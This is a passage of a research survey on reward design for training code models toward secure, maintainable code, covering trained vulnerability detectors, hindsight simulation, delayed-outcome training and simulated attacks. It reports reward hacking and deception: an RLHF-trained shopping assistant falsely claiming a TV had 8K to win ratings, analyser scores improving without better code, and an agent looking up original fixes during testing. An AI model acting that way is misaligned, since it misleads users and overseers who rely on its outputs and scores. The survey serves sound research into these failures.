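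*SecureCodeRL* uses a sum with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, and takes its security score from Bandit, a static analyser for Python. Sijwali and Saha worried that a model that almost never passes a test would learn nothing, so they give partial credit. A program earns an $R_{\text{func}}$ of 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

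Adding the scores together works even less well when programs can get partial credit. A program with a perfect security score that runs but prints nothing gets a reward of $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64$, while one that passes every test but has a security score of zero gets 0.60.

The trial was too small to show whether this matters. It used 20 tasks per model, and the best version passed at least one test on only one of them. Bandit found no faults in any program, so the security score was the same for all of them. More than half of the starting model's programs weren't valid Python, but they still counted as clean.

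### Rewards from a trained detector

Static analysers are an imperfect source of rewards because they can be slow, they cover a fixed list of faults, and many need code that compiles. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, instead trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. They also used another language model to turn real pieces of vulnerable code into 24,000 programming tasks likely to lead to the same kinds of flaw.

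Writing unit tests for that many tasks would have been very expensive. Wu and colleagues instead compare each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{struct}})$$

where $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the old one, and drops to −2 for bigger changes (−0.5 if it's between 30% and 50% shorter). $r_{\text{struct}}$ measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct formatting.

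The last term works like the product in the login example. A secure program of similar length with a structural similarity of 0.8 scores 7.6, and an insecure one of similar length scores 2. An empty program, which has no structural similarity, scores −3 even though the detector finds nothing wrong with it.

However, length and structure are weak substitutes for tests. A login page with one reversed condition that lets in everyone except registered users has nearly the same length and structure as a working page. The method can discourage the model from stripping out large parts of its programs, but it can't directly reward a program for working better than the old one.

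It still did better than two earlier methods that trained models on examples of secure code. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over two test sets. Under the "effective safety rate", a working program gets credit only if it is also secure.

| Training | Secure (%) | Works (%) | Effective safety rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| ProSec | 48.30 | 37.15 | 20.53 |
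| SafeCoder | 43.71 | 40.35 | 20.15 |
| Trained detector | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |

Across the three models in the study, the earlier methods lowered the effective safety rate by 14% to 54%, mostly because far fewer programs worked. The new method raised it by about 10%, or 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it shows that security training can work without greatly reducing functionality. The two goals still conflict somewhat. When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability score from the reward, functionality rose by 3.4 points and security fell by 6.

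The detector makes many mistakes. Averaged over four benchmarks, it catches 81% of vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flags are vulnerable. If half the programs in those benchmarks were vulnerable, it would wrongly flag about 55% of the secure ones. A secure program would then earn the two vulnerability points 45% of the time and a vulnerable one 19% of the time, so the average difference between them would be about half a point instead of two.

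Random mistakes like these weaken the reward without reversing it. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous because the model can learn to exploit them. *SecCodePRM*, the reward model trained on code security, could have learned to make predictable mistakes based on the length of the code. Its developers left out two datasets in which vulnerable examples could be three times as long as secure ones, because a detector could have scored well on them by measuring length.

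*SecCodePRM* also differs in scoring code step by step while the language model is still writing it. A step is roughly a block of code between blank lines. Its training labels come from static analysers, experts and comparisons of vulnerable code with its repaired version. Each step's score $r_t$ is the probability that it's secure minus the probability that it's vulnerable, and the total gives the worst steps the most weight:

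$$R = \sum_t w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

If three steps of a login page score 0.9 and the database query scores −0.8, the plain average is 0.475, which looks fine. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the weighted total is about −0.65, because the dangerous query outweighs the three harmless steps.

On CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, choosing among 20 candidates this way raised the share of working programs by 11.09% and the share of working and secure programs by 12.98%. Some of that gain may have little to do with security, because a general-purpose reward model also beat the baseline by a large margin. *SecCodePRM* also suggests using the step scores as a training reward, which would provide feedback before a program is finished, but doesn't test this.

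### When secure attempts are rare

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work on whole projects, using functional and security tests as the verifiers. They first compared a stronger agent with a weaker one on tasks where both wrote working code. The weaker agent was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it. Differences in security correlated fairly strongly with differences in planning (0.50) and in writing protections (0.65), but only weakly with differences in testing (0.19).

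They then gave Qwen 3.5 35B, the weaker agent, examples of four activities: ordinary coding, coding with a security hint, working out before starting what could go wrong, and writing tests that tell a vulnerable program from a secure one. Next, they tried two kinds of further training.

One approach used reinforcement learning with a staged reward. A solution that works but is insecure receives 0.5, and one that works and is secure receives 1. Solutions that fail receive between −0.5 and −1. This avoids the main drawback of a gate, because the agent still receives some reward for working code that is insecure.

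The agent tries each task eight times, and the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts work but only one is secure, the secure attempt scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. Those scores would be the same if security were worth 0.01 points instead of 0.5, because the division removes the scale. Even a tiny weight on security is therefore enough when the secure version doesn't reduce any other part of the reward, as with a parameterized query. The size of the weight matters when making the code secure lowers the reward for something else.

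But if all eight attempts are insecure, there is no secure one to compare the others with. About 30% of attempts earned the full reward when the agent built web applications from scratch, and only 15% did when it added features to existing projects. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried hints. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher is given a hint about the likely vulnerability. Training then moves the student's choice of each token closer to the teacher's.

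The table shows the percentage of validation tasks solved. "Mixed examples" contains about as many examples as the full set, but none on planning or writing security tests.

| Training | New web apps: works | Works and secure | Existing projects: works | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 18.5 | 58.3 | 13.3 |
| Mixed examples | 43.4 | 24.1 | 54.7 | 10.0 |
| All four activities | 47.7 | 32.2 | 62.0 | 12.7 |
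| All four, then rewards | 51.0 | 33.9 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
| All four, then hints | 46.8 | 32.9 | 60.0 | 15.3 |

Most of the improvement on web applications came from the examples, and the reward added less than two points. On existing projects, the differences in security were small, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Hints slightly reduced the share of working programs compared with the examples alone. Wang and colleagues think the hints sometimes made the agent concentrate on security at the expense of the task.

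The training carried over to some new kinds of flaw. On 78 tasks from SusVibes involving types of weakness absent from the training data, the version with hints raised the share of working and secure solutions from 7.7% to 19.2%. Much of this gain came from writing more working code, since the share of working solutions rose from 20.5% to 38.5%. But the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from 37.5% to 50%. During this test, the agent kept searching online for the projects' original fixes, so the researchers had to block this shortcut.

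### Fewer warnings or better code

The detector that sets the reward is often also used to evaluate the trained model. Yao and colleagues score their models with the detector they trained them on, so the 100% for security in their results means that the detector found no problems. Checking whether the code is really better requires an independent measure.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies, published up to October 2026, of ways to improve AI-written code. Only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. If a method made code more secure but harder to maintain, most studies would not have shown the harm. Of 561 reported improvements in a targeted quality, 161 came with no result for whether the code still worked correctly, and another 143 came with correctness that was unchanged, mixed or worse.

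The review describes more cases of gamed scores. Effectively empty output received a perfect score on a standard maintainability index, with no bad coding habits detected. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the code revisions that had passed the static analyser CodeQL.

The counts are somewhat uncertain because a language model extracted the data and Kadam, the only author, checked them. For about a fifth of the audited entries, an independent coder disagreed about whether a quality had improved.

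In one of Kadam's new experiments, the model Gemma 4 31B learned from a gated reward, which it received only when a program passed the tests and the analysers found no faults. Kadam compared it with the same model without this training. Each model wrote four programs per task, and an analyser-based ranking picked the best.

| Measure | Without training | With gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 |
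| Programs with a security warning (%) | 35.6 | 27.7 |
| Works and is secure, CWEval (%) | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Works and is secure, BaxBench (%) | 40.1 | 38.2 |
| AI judge's maintainability score (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 4.51 |

The training clearly reduced the number of warnings. None of the last three measures, which don't depend on the analysers, changed by more than the margin of error. People who rated a sample of the programs didn't see a clear difference either. The gate seems to have prevented empty programs, but it made the remaining code noticeably better only by the analysers' standard.

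A wider comparison gave a similar result for security. Using the same model, Kadam compared 29 published methods for making code more secure with generating several programs and picking the best. A rule-based detector found fewer insecure programs with 23 of the methods, but only 6 produced a higher share of programs that both worked and were secure when tested, and many of these differences were within the margin of error.

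The earlier methods that Wu and colleagues tested show the same split. SafeCoder raised the 7-billion-parameter model's security score from 61.5% to 67.9% on CyberSecEval, which uses a rule-based detector, but lowered it from 33.6% to 19.5% on CWEval, which runs the programs. Part of that drop may come from broken programs also failing the security tests.

Any loss of functionality is also hard to measure. After the gated training, Gemma scored 88.3% on HumanEval+, an old and widely published set of programming problems, while the comparison model scored 94.0%. Kadam found no clear loss on programming contests held after the model's training data ended. The model may have memorised some of the old problems, or may have had little room to improve on them.

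### Showing raters what the tools find

Most of these rewards use unit tests or comparisons with older programs in place of raters. Developers could instead add a security bonus to a reward model fitted to votes. In the earlier example, sending a code to the user's phone lowered the secure login page's score by one point and cut its share from 60% to 17%. A one-point bonus for passing a security check would bring the share back to 60%, and a two-point bonus would raise it to about 92%. Someone at the company would have to choose the size of the bonus, and so decide how much inconvenience security is worth.

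Another option is to show the rater what the tool has found and let them decide how much it matters. OpenAI took this approach in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code for human trainers. It could point out bugs the trainers had overlooked, but it sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

False alarms could cancel much of the benefit. Without warnings, raters who notice flaws as rarely as the developers in Liu and colleagues' study would give the insecure login page about 54% of the votes, even if they always put security first. Suppose a detector now warns them about 81% of vulnerable pages but also flags 55% of secure ones. If they can tell which warnings are right, the insecure page's share falls to about 14%. If they believe every warning, and choose by layout when the detector flags both pages or neither, the insecure page still gets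 about 49%.

A warning is much more useful if the rater can check it. A message that a page is "possibly insecure" doesn't tell the rater what to check, but one that points to the vulnerable query and shows what an attacker could type lets even a non-specialist try it. The detector from Wu and colleagues already writes out its reasoning, and *SecCodePRM* marks the step where a problem begins, so the output of either could be used to write such a message. Neither paper tests such messages with raters.

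Votes from raters who had confirmed a flaw for themselves would also show researchers how much weight those raters give to security.

### Faults outside the rules

Every verifier checks for a limited set of problems. The one from Yao and colleagues covers 18 types of security weakness. The detector from Wu and colleagues covers more, but during training it checks each program only for the type of flaw that the task was meant to provoke. On a task meant to provoke SQL injection, a model that avoids that flaw but stores passwords in plain text would still earn the points for security.

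Such rules also look for dangerous code, so they can miss the removal of protective code. Kadam cites a study in which a model repeatedly revised programs. When the researchers used a static analyser to decide which revisions to accept, the rate of hidden security losses rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules did not detect when defences were removed.

Design flaws are even harder for a verifier to catch. For example, a shop's website might let customers read each other's invoices by changing a number in the web address. This can happen even if every query is parameterized and every function does what its description says, because the code never checks who is asking. A verifier can recognise the flaw only if it is given the rules for who may see which invoice. Deng and colleagues traced more than half of the flaws in their vibe-coded applications to security rules that the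 user had never mentioned, so a tool would have had no stated rule to check the program against.

Another problem is that maintainability has no agreed test. Yao and colleagues use MyPy, a tool that checks whether a Python program states what kind of data its functions take and return, and uses those data consistently. Their training raised the largest model's pass rate on these checks from 15.8% to 92.3%. The checks are useful, but the shop software with its fourteen copies of the tax rate could pass them all. A reward model trained on several criteria, such as Themis-RM, covers more aspects of tidy code but could also miss the repeated tax rate.

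Adding verifiers therefore shifts the bias from favouring what raters notice to favouring what tools detect. This can be a big improvement, since a tool checks the ten-thousandth query as carefully as the first. It also makes some of the gaps easier to find, because developers can read an analyser's list of rules, whereas raters can't list the flaws they overlook. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning about incomplete goals still applies to whatever the rules leave out. If protecting invoices takes effort and earns no reward, a model trained to satisfy the other checks may do less of it than before.

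## Judging after the outcome, real or simulated

Verifiers find only the faults they were designed to detect. Another approach, outcome-delayed feedback, has raters judge an output after its consequences have appeared, so they don't have to predict, for example, whether a login page will resist an attack. Because consequences can take years to appear, *RLHS* proposes simulating them and showing raters the result before they judge, a method it calls hindsight simulation.

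The paper's main test uses a chatbot that helps customers choose between three products. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see that options A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while option B costs $1,010 but has no stated resolution. The customer can't see the resolutions and has to ask. After the conversation, the customer picks a TV or leaves. A language model, used as a world model, then predicts whether the chosen TV meets the requirement. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning this.

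Ordinary RLHF would collect the rating right after the choice. An assistant trained on such ratings claimed that option B had 8K, and the customer bought it, whereas the assistant trained with hindsight simulation recommended option C.

### Why exaggeration stops paying

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant's words can change that. A hindsight rating depends on what the world model predicts. In simplified form, the two values are

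$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is what the purchase is worth if the facts are $s$, $b(z)$ is the customer's belief about the facts after the conversation $z$, and $P$ is the world model's prediction, which it makes without reading the conversation.

Suppose a TV is worth 1 point if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks option B has a 50% chance of having 8K values it at 0. If the assistant claims it has 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure, the value rises to 0.9. But if the world model gives option B a 20% chance, its value in hindsight is −0.6 whatever the assistant claimed. The assistant can then earn a better rating only by steering the customer towards a TV with a higher value in hindsight.

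The paper argues that this holds even when the world model makes mistakes, because the assistant can't influence them. The assistant can't influence the prediction itself, but a mistake can still reward misleading advice. If the world model wrongly assumed that option B had 8K, the assistant would gain by talking customers into buying it. The rater also remembers the conversation, so a charming assistant might get a slightly better rating than a blunt one.

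### What shoppers thought afterwards

The researchers recruited 200 participants to test the assistants in 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and 10 used one trained with hindsight simulation. Participants rated the assistant after choosing. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers decided whether to keep the product.

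| | RLHF with immediate ratings | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

True utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for option A when the cheapest suitable option was C, at $1,438, would score about 0.77.

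Participants initially rated the assistants almost the same, although one gave much worse advice. Once they knew the result, their rating of that assistant fell by more than a point. They evidently cared about getting the right product but hadn't noticed they weren't getting it. Ratings collected before the result would have given developers almost no reason to prefer the better assistant.

The paper also has evidence that training on immediate ratings makes advice worse. In simulated tests, one small model's average true utility fell steadily during this training and ended at −0.71, while its ratings rose almost to the maximum. With hindsight simulation, its true utility ended at 0.18. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, similarly argues that preference labels from single conversations reward agreement and validation at the expense of longer-term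 outcomes.

People tested the assistants, but during training the language model Llama 3.1 70B served as the customer, the rater and the world model. The researchers compared the model's choices with people's in 10 scenarios, with 30 participants in each. It chose the same assistant as the majority in all 10 and took the same action as the participants 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but agreement is plausible when the question is only whether a TV has the right resolution.

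### From televisions to login pages

In the shopping study, the hidden fact was a single entry in a table, so the world model only had to look it up. No such table exists for whether a new login page is vulnerable. A world model would have to find any flaw before it could simulate the consequences, and if it missed one, it would show the rater a year in which nothing went wrong.

Keeping the simulation independent of the assistant's words is also harder for code. A TV's resolution stays the same whatever the assistant claims about it, but a coding model writes the program whose future the world model has to predict. If the world model reads the code, a comment such as "all input is sanitised" could make its prediction too optimistic. Running the program avoids much of this problem, because comments don't affect what a program does.

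Even a perfectly realistic simulation would often show the rater nothing useful, because most vulnerable pages go a year without a breach. To help the rater, developers would have to simulate an attack deliberately and state how likely it is. Without that probability, raters who see a vivid attack might give security too much weight.

The shopping study had a small version of this problem. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone an assistant had talked out of a bad purchase never learned what they had avoided.

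Buyers could also overpay without finding out. In one failure the paper describes, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks. The simulated result covered only the chosen product, so the customer couldn't discover the $180 overpayment. The researchers also tested a version that reveals everything about all the products, which is easy in a simulated shop but rarely possible elsewhere.

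Finally, a simulation has to run for long enough. The paper proves that stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much an effect counts if it comes one step later, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst results possible in one step. If each month of delay makes an effect count 5% less, a one-year simulation can leave out up to 51% of the largest possible difference, and a five-year simulation up to about 4%. The repeated tax rate in the shop's software might cause no trouble until the second year.

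### Learning from consequences that arrive late

Waiting for the real consequences removes the need for an accurate world model, but somebody still has to connect those consequences to their cause. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) tested how well AI models do this. Sixteen models bought stock for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. When walk-in shoppers found the shelves empty, the lost sales were not recorded. In some versions, restaurants that received too little also ordered less in the following weeks. The models could prevent such shortfalls by paying for emergency supplies.

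Only three of the 16 models made more profit on average than a fixed buying rule. The researchers examined 323 runs in which restaurants reacted to shortfalls. In 69 of them, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own missed deliveries, but in only 12 of those 69 it also protected all six restaurant and catering customers within three days of writing this. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on the protection until day 71. Repenning and Sterman's manager made a similar mistake by blaming lazy workers for a delayed drop in performance.

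These counts somewhat understate the models' performance, because some had protected most customers early on and had little left to change. Still, the gap between 69 and 12 suggests that detecting a delayed harm often isn't enough to change a model's behaviour.

Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on delayed results. They restored earlier runs to a morning between day 60 and day 85, had the model finish the quarter four times, and rewarded it whenever it made more profit than the original run. The attempts shared the same past and the same later random events, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions.

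In a business it hadn't trained on, the model withdrew customers' protection an average of 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. Average profit improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The protection also cost money in quiet quarters, when customers would have kept ordering anyway. An earlier attempt rewarded the model for restocking individual items well, but its profit over 90 days fell even as its daily scores rose.

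The replays show what would have happened under a different decision, which the owner of a safe login page never finds out. They require restoring the whole business to its state on an earlier morning, so developers could use them in simulations but not with real customers.

### Verdicts and corrections

Delayed feedback is also more informative when it includes an explanation than when it gives only a verdict. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem gave AI agents 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, four times each. They didn't retrain the models. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short lesson into an external memory that it could search in later attempts. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

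Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone, and 17.0% with corrections. Of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, it solved 5 at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

For security, this suggests that a model would learn more from a report identifying the vulnerable query than from knowing only that somebody broke into the site. But the test was easier than real deployment. Feedback came immediately after each attempt and was always correct, whereas real feedback, as Tablan and colleagues acknowledge, can be late, missing or wrong. The agents also met the same tasks again, so the results don't show how well the lessons would carry over to new kinds of task. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

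Wrong verdicts could be especially harmful for latent qualities. If an insecure page ran for a year without complaints, the agent would record it as a success and might reuse the page's query on the next site.

### Predicting slow outcomes from early signals

Developers may not have to wait for the final outcome if earlier signals predict it. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed a way to combine several early signals into one prediction. They tested it on a job-training programme in California and found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

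The method uses two sets of data. In an experiment, developers randomly assign users to an old or a new version of a model and record the early signals $S$. In older records, they have the same signals together with the slow outcome $Y$. From these records, they learn the average outcome for each combination of signals, $\mu(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$, which is the surrogate index. The predicted long-term effect of the new version is

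$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid \text{new version}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid \text{old version}]$$

Suppose $Y$ is the hours a company spends maintaining a program over two years. In its older records, each extra analyser warning goes with half an hour more maintenance, and each extra copy of the same code with two hours more. If the new version's programs have four fewer warnings but three more copies, the index predicts $-4 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 2 = 4$ extra hours. The company would have this prediction within days. If it had counted only warnings, the new version would have looked better.

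The crucial assumption is that the early signals capture the whole effect of the new version on the outcome, so that once someone knows the signals, knowing which version wrote the program doesn't improve their prediction. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't fully capture. The usual data can't show whether this assumption fails, because the experiment lacks the final outcome and the older records don't show who received which version. The method also assumes that signals and outcomes are related in the same way in both sets of data.

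An index built from the usual early signals, such as kept edits and complaints, would predict no difference between the safe and the vulnerable login page, because a parameterized query affects none of those signals. The results of a security test would be a much better signal if the test resembled real attacks.

Online platforms have a lot of experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. The paper also reports that in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

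The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook switched off several quality measures for a random group of users, including one against clickbait. After a month, those users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell at first but recovered within three months. As with security and maintainability, the benefit of these qualities is easy to miss early on.

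Early and late effects can also diverge when a change affects groups of people differently. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active and slightly puts off those already likely to leave. Overall activity rises, but more people cancel.

A model trained on a surrogate index may also find ways to improve the signals without improving the outcome. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that had found a link between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that platforms need at least some long experiments to check whether an index works.

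### How long it takes to count breaches

A long experiment on security would have to count breaches, which are rare. Suppose that pages from one version of a model have a 1% chance of a breach each year, and pages from another have a 0.1% chance. The number of deployments needed per version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0099 + 0.001)}{0.009^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

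where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two breach rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would have to watch all 2,100 or so deployments for a year, and would expect about 11 breaches with the first version and one with the second.

| What the developer compares | Time | Deployments per version |
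|---|---|---|
| Breach rates of 1% and 0.1% a year | One year | About 1,050 |
| The same rates, but half of all breaches go unnoticed | One year | About 2,100 |
| The same rates | One month | About 12,800 |
| Breach rates of 1% and 0.8% a year | One year | About 35,000 |
| Simulated attacks that succeed on 40% and 20% of pages | No waiting | About 80 |

A large company might well have this many deployments. It would find it harder to learn of breaches and to determine whether each one came from code its model wrote, a stolen password, or a programmer's later change. After a year, it would probably have replaced both versions anyway.

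Basing the reward on breaches is harder still. Suppose each breach subtracts 1 point from a page's reward. The secure page then averages only 0.009 points more than the insecure one, and with $\beta$ at 0.5, the RLHF formula raises its share from 60% to 60.4%. With a penalty of 100 points, which may be closer to the real harm, the share rises to about 90%. But the reward then depends on a few large penalties, so training would need a huge number of pages to distinguish insecure code from bad luck. Asking the owners to vote after a year wouldn't solve this, since most would have seen no breach, and people who learn from experience tend to underweight rare events.

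### Attacking the program first

Simulated attacks can reveal potential harm before any real harm occurs. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a system that uses the results of such attacks as a training reward. One language model writes short scripts that feed hostile input to a new program. FALCON runs each script in an isolated environment and records what happens. Fixed rules then check the record for signs of harm, such as a crash or an injected command that ran.

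The attacking model only has to find input that might cause trouble, not define the correct result. It can still produce misleading evidence, for instance by writing a script that opens a secret file itself and then reports a leak. FALCON therefore discards scripts that replace the function under attack or carry out the dangerous operation themselves.

Le and colleagues trained two small coding models with this reward, with the fault detector from Yao and colleagues, and with *SecCodePRM*. Unit tests supplied the other half of the reward in every case. The table shows the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure in separate tests.

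| Source of the security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detector | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| *SecCodePRM* | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| Fault detector and *SecCodePRM* | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| Simulated attacks | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| Simulated attacks and fault detector | 57.25 | 70.87 |
| Simulated attacks and *SecCodePRM* | 51.95 | 77.26 |

All the models improved on their own training rewards. But when the smaller model trained on only one of the two rewards that didn't use simulated attacks, its test results eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Adding simulated attacks prevented much of this loss, but combining the other two rewards did not.

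One reason may be that harm is easier to recognise in a record of what happened than in source code. GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when it judged records of attacks and 61% of the time when it judged the code. Seeing that a tester typed one line into a login box and downloaded the customer list might help human raters too, but the study didn't include any human raters.

This reward is reliable only if the attacking model tries the attacks that matter. During training, a program got the full security score unless the rules detected harm, even if every attack script had failed to run properly. The researchers chose this to avoid punishing secure code, but any missed attack then counted in the program's favour. They also reused scripts written in advance, and acknowledge that a model could learn to resist only those. In another test, FALCON's reports helped agents repair their own code in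 the large projects of SusVibes, but GPT-5.4's share of secure solutions rose only from 20% to 25%.

### Learning from flaws that people found

Records of past flaws offer more realistic attacks. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned old security fixes from 344 software projects into 679 training tasks. For each task, an AI agent wrote attack tests that had to distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one. The tests check whether the attack has its harmful effect, so a model can pass with code that differs from the old fix. Training with these tests raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rate of secure solutions by 6.2 percentage points, averaged over three programming languages, compared with 4.4 points for training with the projects' own tests.

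Such records resemble airlines' near-miss reports, since many projects presumably fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it. The approach assumes that future flaws will look like past ones and that the flaws people found are typical of those they missed.

A website's logs could provide another kind of near miss. When an attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` into the safe login page and fails to get in, the server can record the attempt. Developers could replay the input against the vulnerable page and show a rater what the safe page prevented. Someone would first have to distinguish the attempt from ordinary typing errors. Rewarding a model for the number of attacks blocked would be a mistake, because it could earn the reward by blocking harmless users.

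Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and red-team trials, in which hired experts attack a system, can find design flaws that automatic attacks overlook, such as a shop that lets customers read each other's invoices. Bounty reports allow a fair comparison between products only if outsiders look equally hard at each one. If 1,000 people examine one site and report ten flaws, while 20 people examine another and report one, the second site may well be less secure. In a red-team trial, the developer can control the effort, but skilled attackers are too expensive to test every output. Neither FALCON nor *AuraForge* trains on the results of live human attacks, although some of the old fixes in *AuraForge* may have started as bounty reports.

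Developers could test maintainability in much the same way by simulating the work of a future programmer. They could give an agent the shop's software, ask it to change the tax rate, measure how long the agent takes, and count how many of the fourteen copies it misses. The rater would have the result in minutes instead of a year. But the developers would have to guess which changes the shop will need.
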